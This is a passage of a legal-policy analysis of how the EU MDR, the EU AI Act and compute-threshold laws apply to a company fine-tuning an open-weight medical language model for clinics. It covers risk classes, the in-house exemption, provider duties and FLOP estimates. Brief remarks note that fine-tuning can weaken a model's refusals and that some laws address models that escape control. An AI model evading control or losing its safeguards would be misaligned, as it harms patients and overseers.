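The MDR has four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 assigns software to a class according to the harm that could follow from decisions based on it. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.

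The coordination group offers a table as a rough guide:

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

If several parts of the classification rules apply to a device, the strictest one determines its class. A model intended to answer any clinical question is therefore classified by the question where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

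For use A, the closest example is software that ranks chemotherapy options for a health professional. The group puts it in class IIa because it only informs care, even though cancer is a critical disease. The company could argue for IIa if its model gave doctors ranked options with reasons. But under the wording of Rule 11, the class depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause, and a wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill. A notified body might well insist on IIb, or on III if the company claimed that the model diagnoses strokes.

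Use B falls in a higher class. The group puts software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms in class IIb. Telling someone at home whether chest pain can wait is closer to a diagnosis in a critical situation, so the company should plan for class III.

Neither use fits class I, the only class in which a software maker can normally certify its own product, so the company needs a notified body for both. *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, contains the same advice for any software that informs clinical decisions. Needing a notified body also generally makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act, as Chakraborty and Setty (2026) discuss in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*.

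The classes may change because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the MDR, including Rule 11. Legislators were still working on it in March 2026, when Amand-Eeckhout (2026) summarised it for the European Parliament's research service. The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects class I to become the general rule for software, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or above.

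Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* helps explain the disagreement. Under the proposal, software would be class I by default unless it informs or drives care in serious or critical situations, an exception that could cover a few products or nearly all of them. The industry association COCIR objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform" and "drive" are vague. The clinics' model would gain little on either reading, because people will ask it about serious illness. A fine-tune restricted to minor skin complaints might no longer need a notified body.

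### When a hospital makes its own device

A hospital that makes a device and uses it only in-house can avoid most of the MDR, including the notified body. It still has to meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in the MDR's Annex I. Article 5(5) also sets these conditions:

- The hospital doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
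- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market can meet the specific needs of the target patient group at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the design, manufacture, performance and purpose, and explains the device's use to the authority on request.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and any safety requirements it doesn't fully meet.
- It reviews clinical experience and corrects faults.
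- It doesn't manufacture on an industrial scale.

The exemption appears to cover a hospital fine-tuning an open model for its own doctors. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), making a device includes building it from another type of product, and the parts may include products sold for research only. The guidance's examples include software that a hospital develops for its professionals to use on site.

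The condition about equivalent devices is the hardest for a hospital to meet. The group defines a target patient group as people who share a disease, condition or other characteristics, and a model meant to answer any clinical question has no such group. Hospitals usually want a local model for privacy, cost or control, but these are mainly the hospital's needs rather than the patients', and the group excludes devices made purely for financial reasons. A hospital would have a better case for a narrow tool, such as a dosing assistant for children when the certified products cover only adults. If an equivalent certified product came out later, the hospital would have to review its justification, and start switching if that product met its patients' needs at least as well.

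Hospitals can share a device only if they belong to one legal entity, so a network of separately owned clinics can't. Publishing the weights for other hospitals to download would probably count as a transfer. But the group lets institutions share written procedures for making a device, so a hospital could probably publish its training recipe.

Use B falls outside the exemption because the group excludes applications that patients use outside the institution. Under Article 6, anyone who commercially offers diagnosis or treatment online to people in the EU must also use a compliant device, even if the service is free. A tablet in the waiting room might be acceptable, because the group allows patients to use a hospital's own self-tests on the premises.

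A company can't use the exemption because treating patients or promoting public health isn't its primary purpose. The same model would face quite different rules depending on who made it:

| | Hospital, for its own doctors | Company, selling to clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check before use | None in the MDR, though the authority can inspect | Notified body |
| Safety and performance requirements | Apply | Apply |
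| Evidence | The hospital's own documented performance data | Formal clinical evaluation, with follow-up after sale |
| Proof that no equivalent product will do | Required | Not required |
| Use by patients at home | Outside the exemption | Possible if certified for that purpose |

The clinic network can't get round this by buying the company's finished model and calling it in-house. It could also lose the benefit of the company's certification. If it substantially altered the model, it would become the maker of a new device. If it opened a certified doctors' tool to patients, it would change the tool's purpose and need to meet Article 5(5) itself, which it can't do for patients at home. Use B would need its own certification.

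### Whether risk management can start from a purpose

Once the company has stated its product's purpose, the MDR requires it to identify what could go wrong in that use, reduce the risks and monitor those that remain. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) call this sequence "forward-walking" in their paper *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. They argue that it fails for specialised medical language models because the maker can't precisely define the purpose on which every later step depends.

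Their example is an invented assistant that lets general practitioners upload chest X-rays and notes. The maker intends it to support referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85, and not to be used in emergencies. Onitiu and colleagues see three problems:

- **Users create new purposes.** One doctor asks about lung cancer, and another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers both, although the maker assessed only the cancer question.
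- **Fixing one risk leaves or creates others.** The model invents symptoms that aren't in the notes. Human feedback can train it out of plainly false statements, but an invented symptom may be medically plausible and simply not belong to this patient. The maker can't estimate how often this will happen, so it has to judge the risk by severity alone. If it assumes the worst case, the product looks unusable, and if it assumes a mild one, it underestimates the danger.
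- **New uses appear after release.** The model may turn out to handle other diseases or patient groups, and the maker struggles to tell normal behaviour from a malfunction.

In the "backward-walking" alternative that Onitiu and colleagues propose, the maker starts with what the model can do in a type of task, such as answering questions. It then works out which questions the model can handle, how users must phrase them, which risks remain after its fixes, and which failures, such as invented facts, will persist at scale. The maker bases the stated purpose on these findings. They present the approach as a complement to the MDR's process, and the maker would still define, reduce and monitor risks.

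For use A, the company could collect several thousand real questions from the clinics' doctors and sort them by type. If the model answered questions about drug interactions well but questions about children's doses badly, the company would write an intended purpose that covered interactions and excluded children's doses, then add software to block the excluded questions.

In a published response, commentators called the paper timely but doubted the problem was new. Doctors already use drugs and devices outside their approved purposes, and regulators have long had to decide how much of that to leave to medical practice. The commentators also thought that asking makers to foresee every plausible use could make the rules unworkable. Health systems are often better placed than makers to notice problems in use, and giving makers more responsibility would give them more power over how regulation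 works.

The comparison with off-label use is convincing for use A, where a doctor can usually tell that a question goes beyond the product's instructions. It is much less convincing for use B, because a patient who asks about a rash and then about chest pain doesn't know that the maker tested only the first topic. The objection about foreseeing every use is stronger, but the company can partly meet it by blocking the types of question it hasn't tested.

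Onitiu and colleagues' concern about new uses after release needs qualifying for open-weight models. Their account suggests a model that learns from its users, which a frozen model does not do. Doctors may discover abilities that the company never tested, but the model already had them at release. Onitiu and colleagues also base their argument on a hypothetical product, so it doesn't show how often real manufacturers run into these problems.

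### Documenting someone else's base model

The company is the manufacturer under the MDR because it markets the device under its own name. Its technical documentation must let a notified body assess the whole device, including the parameters that the base developer trained. It also needs a quality management system that covers suppliers, but the base developer is hard to manage as a supplier because the company downloaded the model and may never have had contact with the developer.

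The medical software standard IEC 62304 has a category called "software of unknown provenance", and Onitiu and colleagues think many open-source language models belong in it. Under the standard, the maker should identify the component and its exact version, state what the device needs it to do, and review its known faults. For the clinics' model, the file's digital fingerprint would identify the exact version. Known faults are harder to review because base developers don't usually publish a complete list, so the company would have to combine the model card, published safety studies and its own before-and-after tests.

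The company still couldn't describe the 15 trillion tokens used to train the base model. Onitiu and colleagues want new documentation duties for base-model developers. Until those exist, the most useful evidence the company can offer is extensive testing of the finished product, which at least measures the behaviour patients will encounter.

Open weights can also make certification easier because the company can host the model itself. OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025) describes an informal conversation with a senior person at a notified body, who saw hosted models as a serious problem because the provider might change the weights, shorten answers when its servers were busy, or end the contract. Other auditors later told the consultancy that a hosted model was much like any other outside software, and that self-hosted models tend to perform worse.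 These are a handful of anonymous opinions, so the company should ask its own notified body early.

### Retraining a certified model

According to OpenRegulatory, notified bodies expect frozen weights, and any change to them is a new release. The maker can often issue that release without involving the notified body if only the weights changed and the model scored better on its test set. This practice comes from machine learning in general, including software that screens mammograms. It is risky for language models because fine-tuning can raise exam scores while weakening refusals. The maker should rerun its safety tests before calling a retrained model an improvement.

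The coordination group also expects makers to reassess whether their software is a device, and which class it falls in, after changes to its function, intended use or essential design. A maker that moves to a new base model would almost certainly need to involve its notified body. A hospital relying on the in-house exemption has to evaluate and document critical changes, but the MDR doesn't require it to get outside approval.

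The Commission's proposal would let a maker and its notified body agree in advance on future changes to a device, as the FDA already allows through its change control plans. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) describes this provision for devices in general, and RAPS reports that it would cover updates to AI software. The maker would still need to persuade its notified body that statistical limits are enough for a model that writes free text.

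### Reporting incidents

The MDR defines an incident as any malfunction or decline in performance, a use error caused by the design, or inadequate information from the manufacturer. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The company may therefore have to report a serious incident if the model recommends ten times the right dose, even if a pharmacist catches the error.

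Manufacturers must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious public health threat. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side-effects. This duty could suit language models, whose makers expect some wrong answers. A manufacturer might not report each minor error but would have to report a clear increase, which it can do only if clinics share their logs.

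This system largely does not cover in-house devices. The MDR's definition of an incident covers devices made available on the market, and the coordination group refers hospitals to national law for their reporting duties. If hospitals in two countries got the same dangerous answer from the same base model, only one might have to report it.

### Enforcement so far

National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a device, and can make an online service stop. *One tool, many rulebooks* (2026), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, describes language models without CE marking already drafting reports, supporting diagnosis and communicating with patients. It reports that no national authority had addressed this directly by mid-2026, though authorities may have contacted individual firms without announcing it.

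General chatbots are hard cases because the European definition of a medical device relies heavily on the purpose the maker states, and their makers can say they have no medical purpose. A company selling an uncertified medical fine-tune to clinics has no such defence. A hospital that gives a research-only product a medical purpose has to meet the conditions for in-house devices, and the same reasoning should apply if it sets up a general model to help diagnose patients.

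Mondaq's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* describes 2025 guidance that treats app platforms as having duties under the MDR. Those duties could keep an uncertified patient app out of app stores, but they wouldn't affect a model the company installs on the network's own server.

### The United Kingdom

The EU's MDR applies in Northern Ireland, where the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), enforces it, according to a UK government memorandum on the EU proposal. In Great Britain, the MHRA works under separate regulations that date from 2002.

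The British approach also starts with intended purpose. The NHS tells developers to describe what the product does, who it is for, who will use it and where, and warns that the MHRA interprets these points as broadly as possible, as an objective observer would. This is closer to the FDA's approach than to the EU's definition. Saying the clinics' model is for "general information" would be unlikely to persuade an observer who saw it recommending doses.

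According to the MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), an inadequately defined purpose may be a serious failure to meet device requirements. A purpose such as "answers clinical questions" would probably be too vague. The company could use the narrower purpose it developed for its European notified body, but it would need to make sure that the product refuses requests outside that purpose.

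## Applying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

A company that gets its medical model certified under the MDR must also comply with the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A model is a file of parameters, and a system is what people use, which in the invented case is the fine-tuned model together with its chat window, instructions and filters. The duties on models depend largely on how much computing went into training them. The duties on systems depend on their purpose, and the heaviest apply to high-risk systems.

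### How a medical device becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) break the test for regulated products into two conditions. A system is high-risk only if it meets both:

- The AI system is itself a product under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or it is a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires an outside body to assess the product.

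The MDR is on the list. The clinics' model meets the first condition as a product in its own right, because the company sells it separately for a medical purpose and the MDR regulates it directly. Much of the draft concerns safety components, which matter to firms that make AI parts for larger devices.

The second condition depends on the device's class under the MDR. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers on how the two laws fit together, gives these results:

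| Device | Needs a notified body | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Class I software | No | No |
| Class IIa, IIb or III software | Yes | Yes |
| Software a hospital makes for itself under the MDR's in-house exemption | No | No |

Use A belongs in MDR class IIa or above and use B probably in class III, so both are high-risk under the Act. The Act has a single high-risk category, so the difference between IIa and III doesn't matter here. High-risk status also doesn't move a device into a higher MDR class.

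A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own doctors could avoid both review by a notified body and the high-risk rules. The coordination group has promised further guidance because of the risks of in-house AI. However, the Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a hospital that built its own triage software could still face the high-risk duties.

The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The result for the clinics' model is unlikely to change, since it follows almost directly from the text of the Act.

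### What the company must do as provider

The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. In the invented case, the company is the provider. It can add the Act's requirements to the risk management, quality system and technical documentation it already keeps for the MDR, though some of the additions are substantial.

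**Risk management** must cover health, safety and fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination. The company must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds it has defined in advance. It could meet this requirement with a rule that blocks release if the fine-tune is clearly less safe than its chat version, provided it writes the rule down before seeing the results.

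**Data** is the hardest requirement for anyone building on an open-weight model. The data sets for training, validation and testing must be relevant, representative enough of the patients, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The company must also examine them for bias, which it can do for its own question-answer pairs but not for the base developer's training text. It isn't settled whether the requirement covers that text, and the coordination group expects Commission guidelines to clarify this. The sensible reading is that the company is responsible for the data it chose and for testing the finished system for faults inherited from the base model.

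Some of that testing needs sensitive information, such as patients' ethnicity. A new Article 4a allows its use when synthetic or anonymised data isn't enough, but nobody may pass the data to another party. The clinic network therefore couldn't simply send its records to the company for a bias check. The article also lets deployers process such data themselves under the same conditions, so the network could run the check on its own server, where it has the model.

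Documentation includes the system's design, its test results and the computing resources used to develop it. Small firms may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The system must log events automatically throughout its life, so the company's contract with the network should also cover access to these logs.

**Human oversight** has to match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting. In use A, the company's main task is to make the model's limits clear enough that a busy doctor can reject a bad answer. The Act doesn't prohibit use B, but for that use the company would need limits that the model can't override and staff who can step into a conversation. Jacaranda's practice of passing urgent messages to nurses is a reasonable starting point.

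**Monitoring** continues after sale and, where relevant, must cover how the system interacts with other AI. If the clinics' model reads summaries of patients' records written by another program, the company should check for errors that pass from the summaries to the model. Injuries are reported under the MDR. For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.

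### What the clinics must do

The clinic network is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system under its authority. The MDR's "user" is instead the doctor in use A and the patient in use B.

The network has to follow the company's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also monitor the system's performance and tell the company about problems. If the instructions excluded monitor readings and the network let doctors paste them in anyway, the network would breach its own duties, even if the company had met all of its obligations. Patients who use the tool for themselves have no duties as deployers, because the Act exempts personal use.

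### How a clinic turns into a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or anyone else takes on the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

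| What the clinic network does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Puts its own logo on the company's certified tool | The network becomes the provider, though a contract can divide the duties differently |
| Retrains the model on its own records, outside any plan the notified body assessed | The network becomes the provider if the change affects compliance |
| Opens the certified doctors' tool to patients | The network becomes the provider, because the purpose has changed |
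| Sets up a general chatbot to help diagnose patients | The network becomes the provider of a new high-risk system, unless the in-house exemption applies |
| Employs a doctor who asks one question outside the instructions | Probably misuse, with no change of provider |

Whether fine-tuning is a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act does not depend on the amount of training. A short LoRA run on a few thousand examples takes very little computing but could still badly weaken the model's refusals. Fine-tuning should therefore count as a substantial modification until safety tests show otherwise.

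The company is a provider even without Article 25, because it built a new system around a model. The article matters more to a firm that adapts someone else's finished chatbot. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that businesses may become providers by fine-tuning a general-purpose model for a high-risk use, or by selling someone else's high-risk system under their own brand. Paul, Weiss expected separate Commission guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain in the second or third quarter of 2026.

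When the network takes over as provider of that particular system, the company must still help it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This option helps the maker of a general chatbot but does little for the company, whose product is already high-risk.

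Such a statement may not keep the chatbot's maker from being the provider of a high-risk system. According to Paul, Weiss, under the Commission's draft a blanket ban in the terms of service is not enough if the maker's documentation or marketing makes high-risk uses feasible and foreseeable. The maker has to exclude those uses consistently in all its materials.

### What the open-source exceptions leave in place

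The text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The exemption does not lift the Act's bans on certain practices or its transparency duties for systems such as chatbots. If the company gave its clinical tool away under an open licence, the tool would still be high-risk.

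Some open-weight models may not count as open source for this purpose, because their developers' terms restrict what people may do with them.

Two of the Act's exclusions help researchers. The Act doesn't apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which should protect a university that publishes a fine-tune alongside a paper. It also doesn't apply to testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Running a model in a live clinic without showing clinicians its output probably counts as such a test. The Omnibus extended the Act's procedure for real-world testing to products like medical devices, but the MDR's rules on clinical investigations still apply.

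The exception that matters most to the company concerns its supplier. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model, tool or component for it to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. People who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, such as a volunteer who publishes a document-search library, are exempt, but the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models. The developer of a free general-purpose model must therefore make an agreement with the company.

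This is the closest thing in EU law to the documentation duty that Onitiu and colleagues want for base-model developers. The Omnibus strengthened it by explicitly including AI models among the supplies it covers and by adding breaches to the Act's list of finable offences. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for small firms.

It is much less clear how the duty would work when the two parties have never been in contact. The base developer's download terms could perhaps serve as the written agreement, but terms written for everyone are unlikely to mention errors in children's doses. The duty also falls on both parties, so a company that can't get an agreement may be in breach itself. Before choosing a base model, the company should ask whether the developer will sign an agreement. Google is probably the most likely to agree, as with FDA's proposed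 master file.

### How medical devices stayed under the Act

The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, including the MDR. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products covered by the laws in Section B, such as aircraft. For these, the EU adds AI requirements to the sector's own rules instead.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament wanted to go further and move all the product laws from Section A to Section B, which would have taken medical devices out of the Act's direct regime. Talks between Parliament and the member states' governments broke down on 28 April 2026, and Mondaq attributes the delay to disagreement over Annex I. In early May, negotiators agreed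 to move only machinery to Section B. The EU published the final law on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

Medical devices got a compromise with several parts:

- The high-risk rules will apply to them from 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act originally provided.
- By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt acts that limit specific AI Act requirements where laws such as the MDR already give equivalent protection, without reducing protection overall. Parliament or the governments can block them.
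- By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the two laws' paperwork.
- Notified bodies for medical devices can assess the AI requirements under their existing status, if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months, by late January 2028.

Authorities designate notified bodies using a list of codes, with one for medical devices and another for generative AI. A notified body with long experience of software that reads X-rays might not have the generative AI code, so a company should ask about it before signing a contract.

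The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only provide benefits such as convenience or efficiency, as long as their failure wouldn't endanger anyone. This change doesn't affect the clinics' model because the model is the device itself.

### What applies before August 2028

Until then, the company needs certification under the MDR but doesn't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Some other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. Providers and deployers must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus removed the requirement to reach a specific level.

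The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the device's MDR class. In use B, patients must be told that they are talking to an AI system unless that is obvious. Paul, Weiss reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring more than a line in the terms and conditions, and possibly repeated reminders in long or sensitive conversations. Providers must also mark generated text so that software can detect its origin. For systems already on the market by August, they had until 2 December 2026 to do so.

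The high-risk rules apply to a product that reaches the market before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the company lawfully supplied one unit before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model to other clinics. The coordination group's earlier answer was stricter because it counted each unit separately. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may affect public hospitals.

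This grace period suits a frozen open-weight model unusually well. A company could launch one in July 2028, leave its parameters unchanged and sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. But the law has no exception for changes that improve safety, so a company that discovered its model gave dangerous answers might hesitate to retrain it if retraining triggered all of those requirements. The MDR would still require the company to deal with the danger, but the company might add a filter or a warning instead of improving the model. Moving to a new base model would almost certainly count as a significant change, but nobody has yet said how much retraining would count as one.

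### The proposal to take devices out

In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed simplifying the MDR. The proposal would move the MDR to Section B, so medical devices would remain in the Act's scope without having to meet its high-risk requirements. The Commission could restore some of those requirements later through further acts, but none had been proposed when the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?* appeared in March 2026. Parliament failed to get this change in the Omnibus, and the Commission's proposal, which was still before legislators in mid-2026, is now the main route left for it.

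If the proposal keeps the current rule for Section B, the high-risk requirements would not be the only rules that no longer apply to these devices. The duty to tell patients that they are talking to an AI system would also no longer apply, nor would Article 25 or the base developer's duty to make an agreement.

The device industry has wanted AI requirements put into the MDR from the start. MedTech Europe (2026), the trade association for device makers, argued that this would avoid overlapping obligations. It welcomed the delay to 2028 and regards the revision of the MDR as the next chance to resolve the overlap. The law firm Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to plan for "dual compliance" and build the AI requirements into their existing quality system.

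Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte argue in their Petrie-Flom article that patients would lose the most. The Act requires checks for bias between groups and for performance that declines as clinical practice changes, and they say ordinary device assessment covers these problems poorly. Doctors would get instructions with little information about a model's uncertainty. Developers might also suffer if the Commission restored requirements abruptly or if careful firms had to compete with products designed for minimal compliance.

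Neither side gives figures for the cost of the overlap or the harm it prevents. Industry's case is strongest on risk management, quality systems and documentation, where the two laws have similar requirements. But the Act already lets manufacturers combine that work, and the acts due in August 2027 could remove more of the duplication. The critics have the better argument on requirements that have no real counterpart in the MDR. For fine-tuned open-weight models, the most important of these is the base developer's duty to help. The Omnibus compromise handles the overlap more carefully than the December proposal because it removes a requirement only where the MDR already offers equivalent protection.

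The company has to prepare before it knows the outcome. If the proposal becomes law before August 2028, the high-risk requirements may never apply directly to its model. Otherwise, they will apply to any new product from that date. The company loses little by starting with logs, bias checks, thresholds set in advance and a plan for human oversight, because these would also help with MDR certification.

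## Checking whether compute thresholds reach a fine-tune

Device law and the AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a product's purpose. Other rules depend mainly on how much computing went into training the model. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and place duties on the developer of a model trained with more than a set amount, the compute threshold. In the invented case, training the base model took hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, and the company's fine-tuning added a few more. The company needs to know whether those few hours make it a developer under these rules.

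### What the thresholds are for

Lawmakers want to find models with broad and dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, before anyone misuses them. Testing every new model for such abilities is expensive, and experts disagree about which tests to use. Training compute is a cheap substitute that reflects both a model's size and the amount of its training text in one number. Models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, because they have to reserve the chips.

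The lower EU threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute. A model that only transcribes speech stays outside the category however much compute its training took. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must document the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

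The Act itself sets the higher EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this counts as one of the most advanced, and so as a "systemic risk", unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it adversarially, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in this category.

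The number of such models was still small in July 2024, when *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) listed one model on the EU market with officially reported training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP and a few more with estimates above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it. As a remedy, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed to the Commission, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, that the threshold be reviewed regularly.

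California's law on frontier models, SB 53, starts at 10²⁶ FLOP (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A federal executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOP, until a later administration revoked it.

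These laws address a different danger from the one in a clinic. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident involving something like help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that escapes control. The risk from a model that gets children's doses wrong would not meet that definition, even if its training had taken 10²⁷ FLOP, because the model harms patients one at a time.

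### When adapting a model makes someone its developer

All of these laws count the compute used in fine-tuning towards a model's total, so a fine-tune of a model already above the threshold is also above it. However, the fine-tune's maker is not automatically a covered developer.

| Law | Threshold | When a fine-tuner becomes a covered developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | Normally when its own training takes more than one third of the base model's compute |
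| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Same test, and the fine-tuner then takes on the systemic-risk duties |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | When the fine-tuner itself uses that much compute |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably as in California |

California's result depends on two definitions. The compute counted for a "frontier model" includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained such a model and has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on it. A laboratory that uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to train it further is therefore covered, but on the natural reading, a company that uses 10¹⁹ FLOP to fine-tune someone else's frontier model is not.

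An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but it never became law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, above a compute threshold set by a new state agency.

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes its provider, so the Commission addressed this in its guidelines. A downstream modifier, someone who changes another party's model, becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects such a difference when the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

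If the modifier can't find out or estimate the base model's training compute, the threshold is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or one third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the base model is in the systemic-risk category. These fallbacks use the minimum for each category, so they normally make the test stricter than the actual figure would.

The Commission chose a ratio instead of a fixed number because the same training examples need more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would cover some minor changes to large models while missing major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications today reach one third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

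The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a fine-tuner well below one third could in theory still have made a significant change. But in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission treats one third as the dividing line and says fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional cases. A loss of medical refusals also may not count as a change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

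In the strongest criticism of the rule, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg accept one third as a bright line but not as the whole test, because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply. They also argue that anyone who puts their own name on a general-purpose model should count as its provider, as already happens with high-risk systems, and that a firm could avoid this by using a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". The Commission has not adopted this idea, which would make many fine-tuners providers, since they usually rename what they publish.

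The company should read the base model's licence before it calculates anything. A developer outside the EU can clearly exclude the EU market, including use of its model in other people's products there. If the company built on such a model anyway and sold the result in the EU, the Commission would treat the company as the model's provider, however little it had fine-tuned. The company might then have to summarise training text it has never seen.

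Keeping a model in-house doesn't avoid these rules either. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Andrš (2026) warns companies of this in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own doctors therefore relies on the one-third test, just as the company does.

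### The sum for the clinics' model

The Commission accepts a simple estimate for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, takes about four.

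The developer of the base model trained 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The base model is therefore above 10²³ and far below 10²⁵. The company trained on 300 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

| Amount | FLOP | Compared with the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| The company's fine-tuning | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | |
| Fallback trigger, if the base model's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | About 2,300 times more |
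| One third of the base model's compute | 2.4 × 10²³ | About 17,000 times more |

The company's fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the Commission's assumptions for a common data-centre chip, Nvidia's H100 running at half its peak speed, the fine-tuning would take one chip about eight hours, compared with about 15 years to reach the threshold.

The comparison is even simpler when the fine-tune has the same number of parameters as its base. The 6 and the P appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

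D(fine-tune) > D(base) / 3

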